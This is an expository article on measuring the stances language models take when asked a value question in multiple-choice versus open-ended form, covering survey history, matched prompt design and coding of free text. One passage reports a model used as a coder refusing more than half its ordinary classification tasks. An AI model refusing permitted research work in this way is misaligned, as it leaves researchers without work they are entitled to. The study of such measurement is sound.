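# Multiple-choice and open-ended answers to the same value question in language models

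## Asking a language model the same value question in two formats

Language models often produce text that favors one side of a moral or political question. To find out which side, researchers usually give the model the question with a list of answers to choose from, as a pollster would, or let it write freely and infer the side from the text. The two methods often give different results for the same question and model.

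In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models from 2023 the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, in both formats. One of its propositions is "The rich are too highly taxed". The multiple-choice version begins "What is your opinion on the following proposition", states the proposition, and lists four numbered answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A usable reply needs only a label such as "2) Disagree". For the open-ended version, they wrote ten framings, including a street interview, a podcast and a personal blog. In one framing, the model has to write a short opinion piece on the proposition. The reply is then an argument, up to roughly 200 words long for the openly available models. It might grant that high earners already pay a large share of all income tax, then complain about loopholes and close with a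 call for reform, without using the word "disagree". Most readers would count that as disagreement, but some would hesitate if the concession took up half the piece.

A *fixed-option question*, which survey researchers also call closed or multiple-choice, must be answered with one of the listed options. A *free-text prompt* is open-ended: it asks the same question without options and lets the model write its own answer. The *stance* of an answer is the side it takes on the proposition: agree, disagree or neither. "Disagree" and "strongly disagree" are the same stance. In a fixed-option question, the chosen option determines the stance. Free-text answers need *coding*, in which a *coder*, either a person or another model, assigns the stance by a stated rule. Many researchers also add a *forcing instruction*, such as "You have to pick one of the four options", because models often reply that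 an AI has no personal opinions. Röttger and colleagues added one to their free-text prompts too, asking for a "clear stance".

A stance in this sense belongs to a text. Röttger and colleagues write of opinions "manifested in" models rather than opinions that models have. This seems a sensible precaution, since one model can produce text on both sides of a question.

### Questionnaires made for people

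The Political Compass Test consists of 62 one-sentence propositions on six topics, including personal social values (18 propositions), the economy (14) and religion (five). Respondents choose from four options, none of them neutral, so an undecided respondent has to lean one way. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two scales, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian. Critics say the test may be biased and lacks theoretical grounding. Röttger and colleagues chose it anyway, largely because so many others had. They found 12 articles up to February 2024 that used it on language models, ten of them with prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option every time. They also thought that many alternatives, such as the "political coordinates test" used in several studies, had even weaker grounding.

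Social scientists have run the World Values Survey in waves since 1981, interviewing national samples in dozens of countries about religion, family, work, politics and other topics, mostly with fixed answer options. The survey is useful for research on language models because researchers can compare a model's answers with those of people in countries such as Japan or Nigeria. Esin Durmus and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2023, using questions from the survey and from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization.

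Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set out the case for borrowing such surveys. Experts have already picked the topics and worked on the wording. Large numbers of people have already answered, and the pollsters know their age, party and so on. A multiple-choice question also drops easily into a prompt. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls. For each question they read off the probability that the model gave to each answer letter as its next piece of text, set refusals aside, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. That yields a distribution over the options, which they could lay beside the distribution for the American public. Their agreement score for a question with *N* ordered options is

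1 − *W* / (*N* − 1),

where *W* is the Wasserstein distance: the smallest total movement, in probability times steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose there are four options from "A great deal" to "Not at all" and every person picks "A great deal". A model that puts all its probability on the next option down has *W* = 1 and scores 0.67. If it puts everything on "Not at all", *W* is 3 and the score is zero. Nobody has to read a word of what the model writes.

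Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, attribute the dominance of closed questions in surveys mainly to cost. To analyze open answers, a survey team has to develop a coding scheme, have more than one person apply it, and get those people to agree. Open answers are also hard for interviewers to record and make interviews longer. Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, likewise describe how the economics of the survey business gradually drove open-ended interviewing out of large quantitative studies. A language model's free text needs no interviewer and arrives already typed. It still has to be coded, but other models can now do much of that, so the cost argument against open questions is much weaker for language models than it was for surveys of people.

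The more serious doubt is whether multiple-choice questions suit the purpose of the research. Santurkar and colleagues were worried that models express opinions in open-ended use, as chat assistants and writing aids, and may shape their users' views. But those users don't usually give the model four numbered options. This was the main objection of Röttger and colleagues, who cited studies of real conversations from 2023 and 2024. When they tested all 62 propositions in both formats, two models reversed their majority stance on roughly one in three.

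This objection can be overstated. Pollsters learn something from asking people to answer on four-point scales, even though people don't talk to their neighbors that way. An artificial question can be a good measure of ordinary behavior if the answers to it track that behavior. Researchers have to check whether the answers do, and survey researchers had worried about a version of this problem for decades before anyone gave a questionnaire to a language model.

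### What happens with people

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published the best-known experiments in 1979. In the first, they asked two comparable groups of people what they would most prefer in a job. One group chose from five options on a card, and the other answered in their own words, which coders then sorted into categories. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) gives the figures for this experiment.

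| Preferred most in a job | Closed question | Open question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work, feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Anything not on the card | about 1% | nearly 60% |

A majority of respondents chose "accomplishment" in the multiple-choice format, but only about a fifth gave open-ended answers coded as "stimulating work", the nearest category. Some of that gap probably came from the coding, since pleasant or enjoyable work (15.4%) and satisfaction or liking the job (17.0%) had separate categories. Someone who told the interviewer "I'd want to enjoy it" might well have picked "accomplishment" from the card.

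Schuman and Presser ran two more experiments, with options rebuilt from the open answers, to check whether the card was simply a bad list. The new list still covered only 58% of the answers people gave without a list, and the shares choosing the five common categories still differed between the two forms. The format also affected differences between groups. In the first experiment, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement on the closed form, but not on the open form. In the later experiments, the share choosing job security fell with education, again only on the closed form.

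Schuman and Presser presented indirect evidence that when an open question and a properly constructed closed question produce different answers, the closed answers are sometimes more valid, both in how they classify people and in how they relate to other variables.

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* (2021) describes a more recent case. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked American voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Among voters who heard a list of five issues and could volunteer another, 58% chose the economy. Among those who had to come up with an issue themselves, 35% named the economy. Only 8% of the first group gave an answer that was not on the list, compared with 43% of the second. Pew's original results table gives 38% for the open version, which was put to 744 voters. That table combines the economy with jobs and allows several answers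 per person, which may explain the three-point difference. With either figure, the gap between the two formats is at least 20 points.

People answer open and closed versions of a question differently partly because they keep to the listed options. Adding an "other" option generally doesn't help much, according to Krosnick and Presser, because respondents tend to stay with the choices the interviewer spells out. People also use the options to work out what the question is about. When Schuman and Presser asked for the most important problem facing the country, far fewer people mentioned crime on the open form than chose it on a closed form that listed it. People probably thought of crime as a local problem until they saw it listed as a national one. The closed question was arguably better here, since everybody had the same range of problems in mind.

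Propositions like those in the Political Compass have a further problem, which is that some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Schuman and Presser tested for it with two opposite statements, one that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and one that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. If wording made no difference, the share agreeing with one statement should equal the share disagreeing with its opposite. But 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame, while only 43.2% disagreed that social conditions were more to blame. Pew Research Center recommends offering a choice between two statements instead, and notes that acquiescence is stronger among less educated respondents and when an interviewer is present. Neither condition has an obvious counterpart in a language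 model, so whether models show the same bias has to be tested separately.

### What a gap can and cannot show

The human experiments suggest that a gap between formats does not prove there was no opinion to measure. Most of the people in the job survey presumably had preferences about jobs, but their answers still differed between formats because the list narrowed what they considered or changed how they understood the question, or because coders drew the categories differently.

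Survey researchers can detect missing opinions more directly by asking about something people cannot have a view on. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that few respondents, if any, would have known of, yet 30% expressed an opinion. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, the figure fell to 10% or less. It took this different experiment to show that people sometimes make up answers on the spot.

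The analogy with models is imperfect in two important ways. First, the open and closed experiments with people mostly concern questions with many possible answers, such as job values or national problems, where a short list inevitably leaves some out, while a proposition about taxing the rich has only two sides. Second, the four Political Compass options leave out the middle, so a model that would write a balanced essay cannot record a neutral position. In two series of experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, explicitly offering people a middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percent in one series and 15 to 49 percent in the other.

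The other difference helps researchers who study models, because they can put both versions of a question to the same model in separate conversations, with nothing carried over, and see directly whether its answer reverses. Pollsters normally give each person only one version and compare groups, so they see percentages shift without learning whether any particular person would have reversed. Röttger and colleagues consider the instability they found in models much more extreme than anything known from people. They did not give people the same prompts, so this is more a judgment than a measurement, but it is plausible for the models they tested.

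A comparison of formats first has to measure how much more often stances differ between formats than between rewordings of a prompt within one format. It then has to explain the difference, since a bias toward agreeing, a missing middle option and a coder's mistake can all produce the same gap. It also has to address which format to believe. Kalton and Schuman point out that there is no outside record to check an opinion against, so experiments of this kind usually show that the form of a question matters without showing which form is best. Researchers can partly get around this with a language model by collecting as much of its other writing as they like, including essays and advice, and testing which format better predicts the stances in it.

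## Writing two versions of a question that differ only in format

Suppose a model agrees with a proposition in a multiple-choice question and then argues against it in an essay. The format may be the reason, but the researchers may also have included an instruction to take a side in only one of the prompts, or reworded the proposition to sound natural in the essay prompt. A well-matched pair of prompts differs only in format, which rules out these other explanations.

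Röttger and colleagues' template for the Political Compass has four parts: an opening question, the proposition, the list of options and the forcing instruction. The last two are optional and can be included independently, which gives four possible prompts. A prompt with options usually also includes an instruction to pick one, so it is easy to add or drop both parts together.

### Options and force

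| | No forcing instruction | Forcing instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options listed | What is your view of this statement? "The rich are too highly taxed." 1) Strongly disagree 2) Disagree 3) Agree 4) Strongly agree | What is your view of this statement? "The rich are too highly taxed." 1) Strongly disagree 2) Disagree 3) Agree 4) Strongly agree. You must take one side. |
| No options | What is your view of this statement? "The rich are too highly taxed." | What is your view of this statement? "The rich are too highly taxed." You must take one side. |

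Comparing the two prompts within a column isolates the effect of format, because only the list of options changes. Comparing within a row isolates the effect of forcing an answer. Diagonal comparisons change both at once. One of them, forced multiple choice against unforced free text, compares the usual test with something closer to ordinary use. It can show whether the usual test is misleading, but not whether the options or the forcing caused the difference.

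If two versions of a question differ both in format and in whether the model is forced to answer, comparing them can even get the direction of the format's effect wrong. Suppose a model disagrees with the tax proposition in 30% of unforced replies and 60% of forced replies when it is given options, and in 50% of unforced replies and 90% of forced replies in free text. Removing the options raises disagreement by 20 points without forcing and by 30 points with it. But a researcher who compares only forced replies with options to unforced free text will see disagreement fall by 10 points.

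Röttger and colleagues ran three of the four combinations, leaving out unforced free text. In their unforced multiple-choice run, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant one did so only about three-quarters of the time, which shows why so many researchers force a choice. But discarding the invalid replies would be a mistake. Two of the team read 100 of them and found arguments for both sides in 63% and for one side in 22%. It seems better to code these replies by the same rule as the free text, so that a balanced reply counts as "neither" in both formats.

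The forcing instruction should have the same wording in both versions, so it can't be "pick one of the four options". Wording that fits both versions can still reintroduce options. For example, the free-text prompts of Röttger and colleagues asked for a clear stance "by either agreeing or disagreeing", which gives the model two options. "You must take one side" avoids this, but leaves more replies that a coder has to interpret.

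### The rest of the prompt

Both versions should state the proposition in exactly the same words. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The seven models with downloadable weights switched sides in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of free-text pairs. The three closed models, which included Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, did so in 7.3% and 1.2%. A researcher who reworded the items while changing the format could easily mistake reversals like these for an effect of format.

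Both versions also need the same option to stay neutral, which the four options of the Political Compass don't include. For the unforced pair in the table, a fair solution is to add "5) Neither agree nor disagree" to the options and "You may also say that you neither agree nor disagree" to the free-text prompt. The forced pair should have neither addition. Comparisons within a row then vary both the forcing and the availability of a neutral answer, but comparisons between formats still vary only the format.

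Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* that adding answer options to only one of two tasks can change the correlation between their results. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority, and ranked 16 values by the answers. They then ranked the same values by the actions each model chose in 3,000 written dilemmas. Both tasks used fixed options rather than free text, but the study correlates two measurements of the same thing, as a comparison of multiple-choice and open-ended answers does. When both tasks forced a choice between two answers, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. Adding "equal" and "depends" to the abstract questions alone raised it to about 0.7. Adding them to the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

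Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the extra options filter out weak preferences in the abstract questions, which is plausible. The collapse, however, occurred because they left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models chose "equal" or "depends" so often that few decisive answers remained to rank. Even in the abstract questions, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. So giving both versions a neutral option is fair but doesn't guarantee a usable comparison. Researchers should report how often each model chose the neutral option and be wary of any agreement score computed from the remaining answers.

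The same goes for the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) and for any persona or information about the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that telling a model its user was liberal rather than conservative shifted the open models' answers by 0.83 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. The shifts were 0.61 and 0.68 points for the two closed models with enough usable replies. Using the same persona in both versions removes the confound, but the persona can still change the size of the gap. In *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), Llama 3's forced-choice and free-text answers to the Political Compass diverged more when the prompt included the description "far right". Left-leaning descriptions produced much smaller gaps across all the models. A result from one persona therefore shouldn't be treated as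 the model's default behavior.

The position and strictness of an instruction about answer format can affect results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes tests of how often models abandon an answer when the user objects. Moving the format instruction from the objection to the original question raised that rate for one small Qwen model and lowered it for another. In a free-form version of the test, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned its answer 80.1% of the time under the strictest format instruction and 59.5% of the time with none. The simplest precaution is to put the instruction that forces an answer in the same place in both versions, such as the last line.

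Option order is harder to match because open-ended questions have no options to order. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out how the Political Compass is scored and calculated the result for a model that always picks the first option. With "strongly disagree" listed first, the model would land 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to 10, whatever the propositions say. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports large, systematic order effects in the closed questions for all three models tested. *GYROval* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models' survey answers move toward uniformly random choices after correction for order and labels. Researchers should run the list in both directions, and change the labels too, before treating the average as the fixed-option result.

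### A negated twin and a fresh conversation

A pair of prompts is more informative if each proposition also has a negated version, such as "The rich are not too highly taxed". Schuman and Presser used opposite statements about crime for the same reason. If the model must always choose a side, the shares agreeing with the original and with the negated version should add up to 100%, so shares of 70% and 60% would suggest a bias toward agreeing. Both formats need the negated version, since the bias may be stronger in one of them.

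"The rich are taxed too little" doesn't work as the twin, because someone who thinks current taxes are about right would reject both it and the original. Negating the proposition is also safer than negating the question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares five phrasings, including "do you agree", "don't you agree" and a version about disagreeing. "Don't you agree" is ambiguous, and answering "no" to the version about disagreeing is a double negative that means agreement.

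Pairing each proposition with its negation also matters for questionnaire scores. According to Debevc and colleagues, agreeing with the 18 economic propositions in the Political Compass moves the score left on nine and right on nine. The 43 social propositions split 12 to 31, so a model that agreed with everything would get a lopsided social score. Röttger and colleagues mention an early test in which GPT-3.5 looked substantially more centrist on a negated version of the questionnaire, as one would expect if a bias toward agreeing had shaped part of its original score.

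Each question should start a new conversation. Otherwise the model's earlier answers stay in its context, and a model that has just chosen "disagree" may write an essay to match. The order of the propositions then also affects the answers. One study in the same review shuffled the propositions 100 times and got substantially different results across runs.

A study sometimes has good reason to keep its questions in a single conversation. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) did this with 143 World Values Survey questions to test whether a model's answers relate to one another as a person's do. In one setup, Mistral's answers were much more rigidly related to one another than American respondents' answers were. Testing consistency within a questionnaire needs a different design from comparing formats.

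### Genre

Free-text prompts often specify what kind of text to write. Asking for a blog post, for example, removes the answer options but also changes the audience, the tone and sometimes the speaker. Röttger and colleagues' free-text templates all include this kind of framing and their multiple-choice templates don't, so their comparison can't separate the effect of genre from the effect of format.

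To isolate the effect of genre, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, kept the answer format fixed as a choice between two options, A and B. They changed only the deployment context, meaning the task the model was doing when it chose. The model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or it got only the question. It could reason for up to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) before choosing. In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic, with 20 repeats of each query in each context.

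For each model and trait, the researchers compared the choices made in every pair of contexts, and found a significant difference in 37% of 300 tests. They then tested the effects of ordinary rewording and temperature on Llama 3.3 70B, the most context-sensitive of the open models. On that model, context produced significant differences in 22 of 60 tests, rewording in 3 of 30, and temperature in 8 of 150. The contrast is large, although counts of significant results are only a rough guide to effect size because they also depend on how much data goes into each test.

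In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving a life in some region or receiving a million dollars. Their rankings of the outcomes changed little between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. The implied exchange rates between outcomes were much less stable: for the median pair, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most context-sensitive model in both experiments, so greater capability doesn't seem to remove the problem. Genre probably matters less for propositions where the model strongly favors one answer than for those where it could go either way, and answers to the latter are also the most likely to change between formats.

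Researchers can separate the effects of format and genre in two ways. They can put the genre in both versions, with the four options in only one of them: "You are writing a blog post about the statement 'The rich are too highly taxed.' What position will the post take?" Or they can go in steps, from options to a plain free-text answer and then to a blog post, so that the first step measures the effect of format and the second measures the effect of genre. The stepwise design requires an extra set of prompts but gives a result closer to real writing. The bare question is not a neutral baseline in either design. In the country experiment, all five models leaned further toward the Global North under the bare question than on average across contexts.

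### Reasons and temperature

Researchers can ask a model to answer a fixed-option question with only a label, or let it give its reasons first. A label alone is easy to process and matches most earlier work, but the model then has to choose before writing any argument, while in an essay it may reach its stance as it writes. To isolate the effect of the list of options, researchers can have the model write a paragraph in both versions and, in the fixed-option version, choose an option at the end. Stating the stance first and the reasons after also works if both versions use that order.

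One variant withholds the options until the model has answered freely. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) describes a test in which models first compared two government agencies without constraints. The follow-up question was which agency the answer had described as more liberal, with "tie" allowed. Because the options come after the text, they can't influence it, but this also makes the result a coded free-text answer rather than a fixed-option one.

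Debevc and colleagues compared direct choice with a similar procedure in which the model writes an answer before choosing. Writing first moved the average position by 0.65 points on the economic scale and 0.72 on the social scale, though these shifts could be due to chance. With a separate reasoning mode switched on, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two procedures, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

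In a fuller comparison, Libovický had four small models answer the World Values Survey with a number alone or with reasons first, both at *temperature* zero and with random sampling. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next token. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely token (greedy decoding). The table shows the mean squared difference between each model's answers and the average answers of American respondents, with all answers scaled from 0 to 1.

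| Model | Number only, temperature zero | Number only, sampled | Reasons first, temperature zero | Reasons first, sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For scale, the difference between Americans' and Britons' answers was 0.009, and the largest difference between any two of the six countries, Germany and Iran, was 0.069. When Mistral gave reasons first, its answers were either fairly close to Americans' or much further from them than Iranians' are from Germans', depending only on the temperature. Libovický recommends asking for reasons first and sampling the answers, which gave the best match for three of the four models. The exception was EuroLLM, whose sampled answers matched less well when it gave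 reasons. A closer match with Americans doesn't make a setup a better measure of what the model would write elsewhere.

Sampling at temperature zero doesn't show how close a decision was. A model that would choose "disagree" 51% of the time gives the same answer as one that would choose it 99% of the time. Temperature zero also affects the two formats differently. If the model replies with only a label, the answer at temperature zero is the most probable option. An essay consists of hundreds of choices, and taking the most probable token at every step doesn't necessarily produce a typical essay, or even one with the most common stance.

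Lowering the temperature does not remove the uncertainty. When Debevc and colleagues varied the temperature, the total variation in scores for the more capable models stayed roughly the same, but at low temperatures more of it came from small changes in the prompt. A result from one prompt run at temperature zero therefore looks perfectly stable, even though a different opening line might have reversed it.

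### How many templates and samples

Templates and samples deal with different kinds of variation. Debevc and colleagues separate them with a standard identity. If *C* is the score and *s* is the prompt, then

Var(*C*) = E[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var(E[*C* | *s*]).

The first term is the randomness of replies to a single prompt, averaged over prompts. The second is the variation between prompts in the average reply. More samples per prompt help estimate the first term more precisely, but only more templates can do this for the second.

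Suppose the share of replies agreeing with the tax proposition averages 60% across templates, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If a researcher draws all 100 replies per format from one template, the estimate has a standard error of about 20 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of template. Drawing ten replies from each of ten templates reduces the standard error to about 8 points.

With too few samples, the majority answer can also flip between formats by chance. If a model disagrees with a proposition 60% of the time in both formats and agrees otherwise, five independent replies per format will produce opposite majorities about 43% of the time. With 100 replies per format, this happens about 3% of the time. Far fewer replies are enough for propositions on which the model almost always takes the same side.

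Published designs vary widely in how many prompt variations and repeats they use. Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, used 420 prompt variations on the 62 Political Compass propositions with six models, producing about 156,000 replies. Debevc and colleagues drew 300 combinations of eight features, including language, instructions and option order, for each model setup. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues repeated each prompt five times. Libovický found that the mean squared difference stabilized after about 100 samples, while a measure comparing whole distributions of answers needed several hundred.

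Ten templates with ten samples each seems a reasonable minimum for comparing stances, though close propositions should get more samples. The templates should come in pairs, with the same opening question in both formats, so that the researcher can compare the two versions in each pair before averaging.

### Faults in published pairs

Differences in wording are easy to miss when a paper describes both versions of a question as covering the same issue. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found multiple-choice and free-text scores on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of matched cases for the open models. The mismatches in the rest can't be attributed to format alone, because the prompts also set different tasks. The multiple-choice prompts used a five-point scale, while the free-text prompts avoided asking directly for an opinion and limited the reply to 50 words. In one experiment, the multiple-choice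 version also presented a claim to agree or disagree with, while the free-text version turned the claim into a question. The researchers say these differences prevent them from isolating the effect of format.

Even when both prompts push the model to answer, one may push harder. The multiple-choice prompts of Röttger and colleagues told the model to pick an option "or I will lose my job", and to answer only with the label, while their free-text prompts just asked for a clear stance. The two versions therefore differ in how hard they push and whether they leave room for reasons, as well as in format. I don't expect these differences to explain every change in the model's answers, but they make it hard to tell how many changes the options alone would have caused.

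Using only one template per format is the most common shortcut and the easiest fault to spot. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used a case study to show how narrow experiments can give an incomplete picture of a model's cultural leanings, and called for systematic robustness checks. Readers can check how many templates a study used in each format and how often answers differed between templates of the same format. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when Röttger and colleagues asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when they asked for its "view". A study with one template per format could have mistaken the effect of that one word for an effect of the format.

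## Coding the free text and measuring disagreement

Once the two prompts match, the multiple-choice answers can be counted directly, but someone still has to decide which side each essay takes. If a model chooses "disagree" and then writes an essay against the proposition, a coder who misreads the essay as agreement will record a reversal that didn't happen. Even if every answer is coded correctly, the answers will differ somewhat between formats by chance.

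### Categories and a written rule

Agree, disagree and neither are enough categories for most comparisons, though some researchers use finer scales. *IssueBench* (2025), a large collection of realistic writing requests on political issues, has six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral, mostly con, only con and refusal. Researchers can merge fine categories afterwards, but they can't split coarse ones without coding everything again. (Coding text for values such as privacy or loyalty takes a different set of categories altogether.)

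The rule for assigning categories can be so short that it leaves every hard case to the coder's judgment. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 as the coder, showing it the proposition and the text and asking, "Does this text agree or disagree with the proposition?" It had to answer in one word, and anything other than "agree" or "disagree" counted as "neither".

The *IssueBench* classification prompts are up to 380 words long and sort responses by the share of text given to each side. A "mostly pro" response gives about 90% of its emphasis to the favorable side, and a neutral one is roughly balanced. A response split 70–30 fits neither label, because it is too lopsided for "neutral" and not lopsided enough for "mostly pro". The definition of label 4, "mostly con", also describes its typical example as a core case of label 2, "mostly pro", apparently because of a copying error.

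Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, coded responses by their verdict instead. Their scenarios describe a government limiting some right, and a response "conditionally rejects" the measure if it disapproves but concedes a few cases where it could work. They used the same five definitions in the multiple-choice prompt and the coder's prompt, which other researchers should copy because it gives each label the same meaning in both formats.

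The two kinds of rule can code the same essay differently. For example, an essay on taxing the rich might spend half its length on how much high earners already pay, then close with a call to tax them more. A share-of-text rule would code it as neutral, while a verdict rule would code it as disagreeing that the rich are too highly taxed. A multiple-choice answer records only a verdict, so a comparison of formats should code the essay by its verdict too.

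### Hard cases

A response that argues both sides without reaching a conclusion counts as "neither". If it reaches a conclusion, that conclusion determines the code, however long the concessions are.

Of the 100 invalid replies that Röttger and colleagues read, 95 contained a disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion, including most of those that argued for one side. Coding every disclaimer as a refusal would miss the views in those replies, so it is better to ignore the disclaimer and code what follows it. Some texts argue for one side throughout without endorsing it. Most readers would probably take that as a view, so coding it as one seems right, but researchers should mark these texts and check whether the result changes when they are coded as "neither".

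An essay's general claim determines its stance, even when the essay makes exceptions. If the proposition is that the rich pay too much tax, an essay arguing that they do, except for those who inherited their money, counts as agreement. An essay arguing that they pay too little, except in a couple of high-tax countries, counts as disagreement.

In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) put questions from cultural surveys to models in both formats. Asked how justifiable abortion is, models sometimes replied that the decision belongs to the woman and her doctor, and Kabir and colleagues counted such replies as unclassifiable. Wright and colleagues gave their coder a very similar text as an example of strong disagreement, because their proposition was that abortion should always be illegal. Both classifications are defensible, since a text can take a clear side on one proposition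 and none on another about the same subject. The coder therefore has to see the exact proposition, not just the topic.

**Refusal.** A refusal and a balanced essay both count as "neither", but they are different behaviors and deserve separate labels. They can be hard to tell apart. The two people who read the 100 invalid replies for Röttger and colleagues disagreed on 18, and in ten of those only one of them saw a refusal.

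The coder can also refuse. Samway and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as their coder, but it refused more than half the time, so they switched to GPT-4.1. A rule that maps every unexpected reply to "neither" would count such refusals as neutral essays without flagging them. Researchers should treat them as missing data and have another coder classify those texts.

### The labelled sample and the model coder

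To find out how well a coder follows the rule, people have to label a sample of the texts themselves. At least two should work independently, without knowing which model wrote which text, and a third can settle disagreements. The sample also needs enough texts in each category, which a random draw may not provide. Of the 200 texts that Röttger and colleagues labelled, 158 disagreed, 32 agreed and only ten did neither. The labels were more evenly spread across the 500 texts in *IssueBench*, where each of the six covered between 11% and 27%.

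Part of the sample should stay unused until the coder's prompt is final. Wright and colleagues used 100 labelled texts to choose a prompt and another 100 to test it. *IssueBench* reports the score of the best of 104 combinations of model and prompt on the same 500 texts used to choose it, so that score is probably slightly too high.

The coder's prompt should ask for evidence before the label. The coder in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of opinions in groups of model agents, must first quote the phrase that shows the position and its strength. The quote also lets a person check a doubtful label in seconds. The prompts of Samway and colleagues and of Kabir and colleagues ask for the label first, so the reasoning that follows cannot affect it. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, sensibly tells the coder not to infer a stronger or more socially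 desirable answer than the text states.

Having a second model code the texts shows whether the result depends on the first coder's quirks. Kabir and colleagues had GPT-4o code all the texts, including some it had written, so they had Claude Sonnet 3.7 recode 100 of them. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) uses the majority vote of three coders from China, Europe and the United States, none from the same developer as any model under test. Three coders seem well worth the extra cost on contested political topics, since a coder's own leanings may affect its labels.

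Agreement between model coders can't replace human labels, because the models may share a mistake. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three people and three models rate the same 200 texts. The people's ratings correlated at 0.77 on average and the models' at 0.79. But correlation ignores constant differences between coders, so two coders' ratings would correlate perfectly even if one coder rated every text exactly one point higher than the other.

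### Accuracy, kappa and recall

The coder that Röttger and colleagues used matched the human labels on 99% of Mistral's texts and 100% of GPT-3.5's. These figures are less informative than they look because 79% of the texts disagreed with their proposition, so a coder that always answered "disagree" would have matched 79% of the labels.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

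Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both coders assigned labels at random but kept their own overall shares of each label. For the coder that always answers "disagree", both values are 0.79, so kappa is zero. The real coder made one mistake in 200 texts. With the human shares of 79%, 16% and 5%, chance agreement is about 0.79² + 0.16² + 0.05² = 0.65, and kappa is near 0.99, so the coder was very good on these texts. With the same shares, an accuracy of 87% would give a kappa of only 0.63.

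*Recall* for a category is the share of the texts humans put in that category that the coder also puts there. The coder that always answers "disagree" has a recall of 100% for "disagree" and zero for the other two categories. Recall reveals poor performance on rare categories that has little effect on overall accuracy, but estimating it requires enough texts in each category. If there are only ten "neither" texts and the coder labels all ten correctly, its true recall could still be about 70%.

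| Study | Human-labelled texts | Labels | Agreement between people | Coder against people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Röttger and colleagues | 200 | 3 | κ = 0.93 | 99% and 100% |
| Wright and colleagues | 100, plus 100 for choosing the prompt | 3, merged from 5 | κ = 0.68 | 87% |
| Kabir and colleagues | 200 | survey options or "unclassifiable" | settled by consensus | 95.7% |
| Samway and colleagues | 100 | 5 | 56%, κ = 0.43 | 80% and 62% |
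| *IssueBench* | 500 | 6 | 97.2% | macro F1 0.77 |
| *Emulate or Estimate?* | 200 | survey options or "unusable" | one person | 74%, κ = 0.66 |
| *Redundancy Is Not Independence* | 1,473 | 7 | one person | 62% |

(Macro F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a coder's labels in a category that are right, and averages the result over categories.)

The texts and labels differ too much to rank the coders from the table. Röttger and colleagues told the models to take a clear stance, which makes the answers easy to code. Wright and colleagues used a smaller coder and didn't force the models to take a stance, and even people agreed less about what the answers meant. Finer labels also lower the scores. When Wright and colleagues used all five labels, the kappa between people dropped from 0.68 to 0.59. Merging "only" with "mostly" raised the *IssueBench* score from 0.77 to 0.88, and the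 coder almost never mistook a pro text for a con text or the reverse. The coder in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* mostly erred by choosing labels that were too extreme, typically by one step. Errors like these matter little for judging whether the stance reversed.

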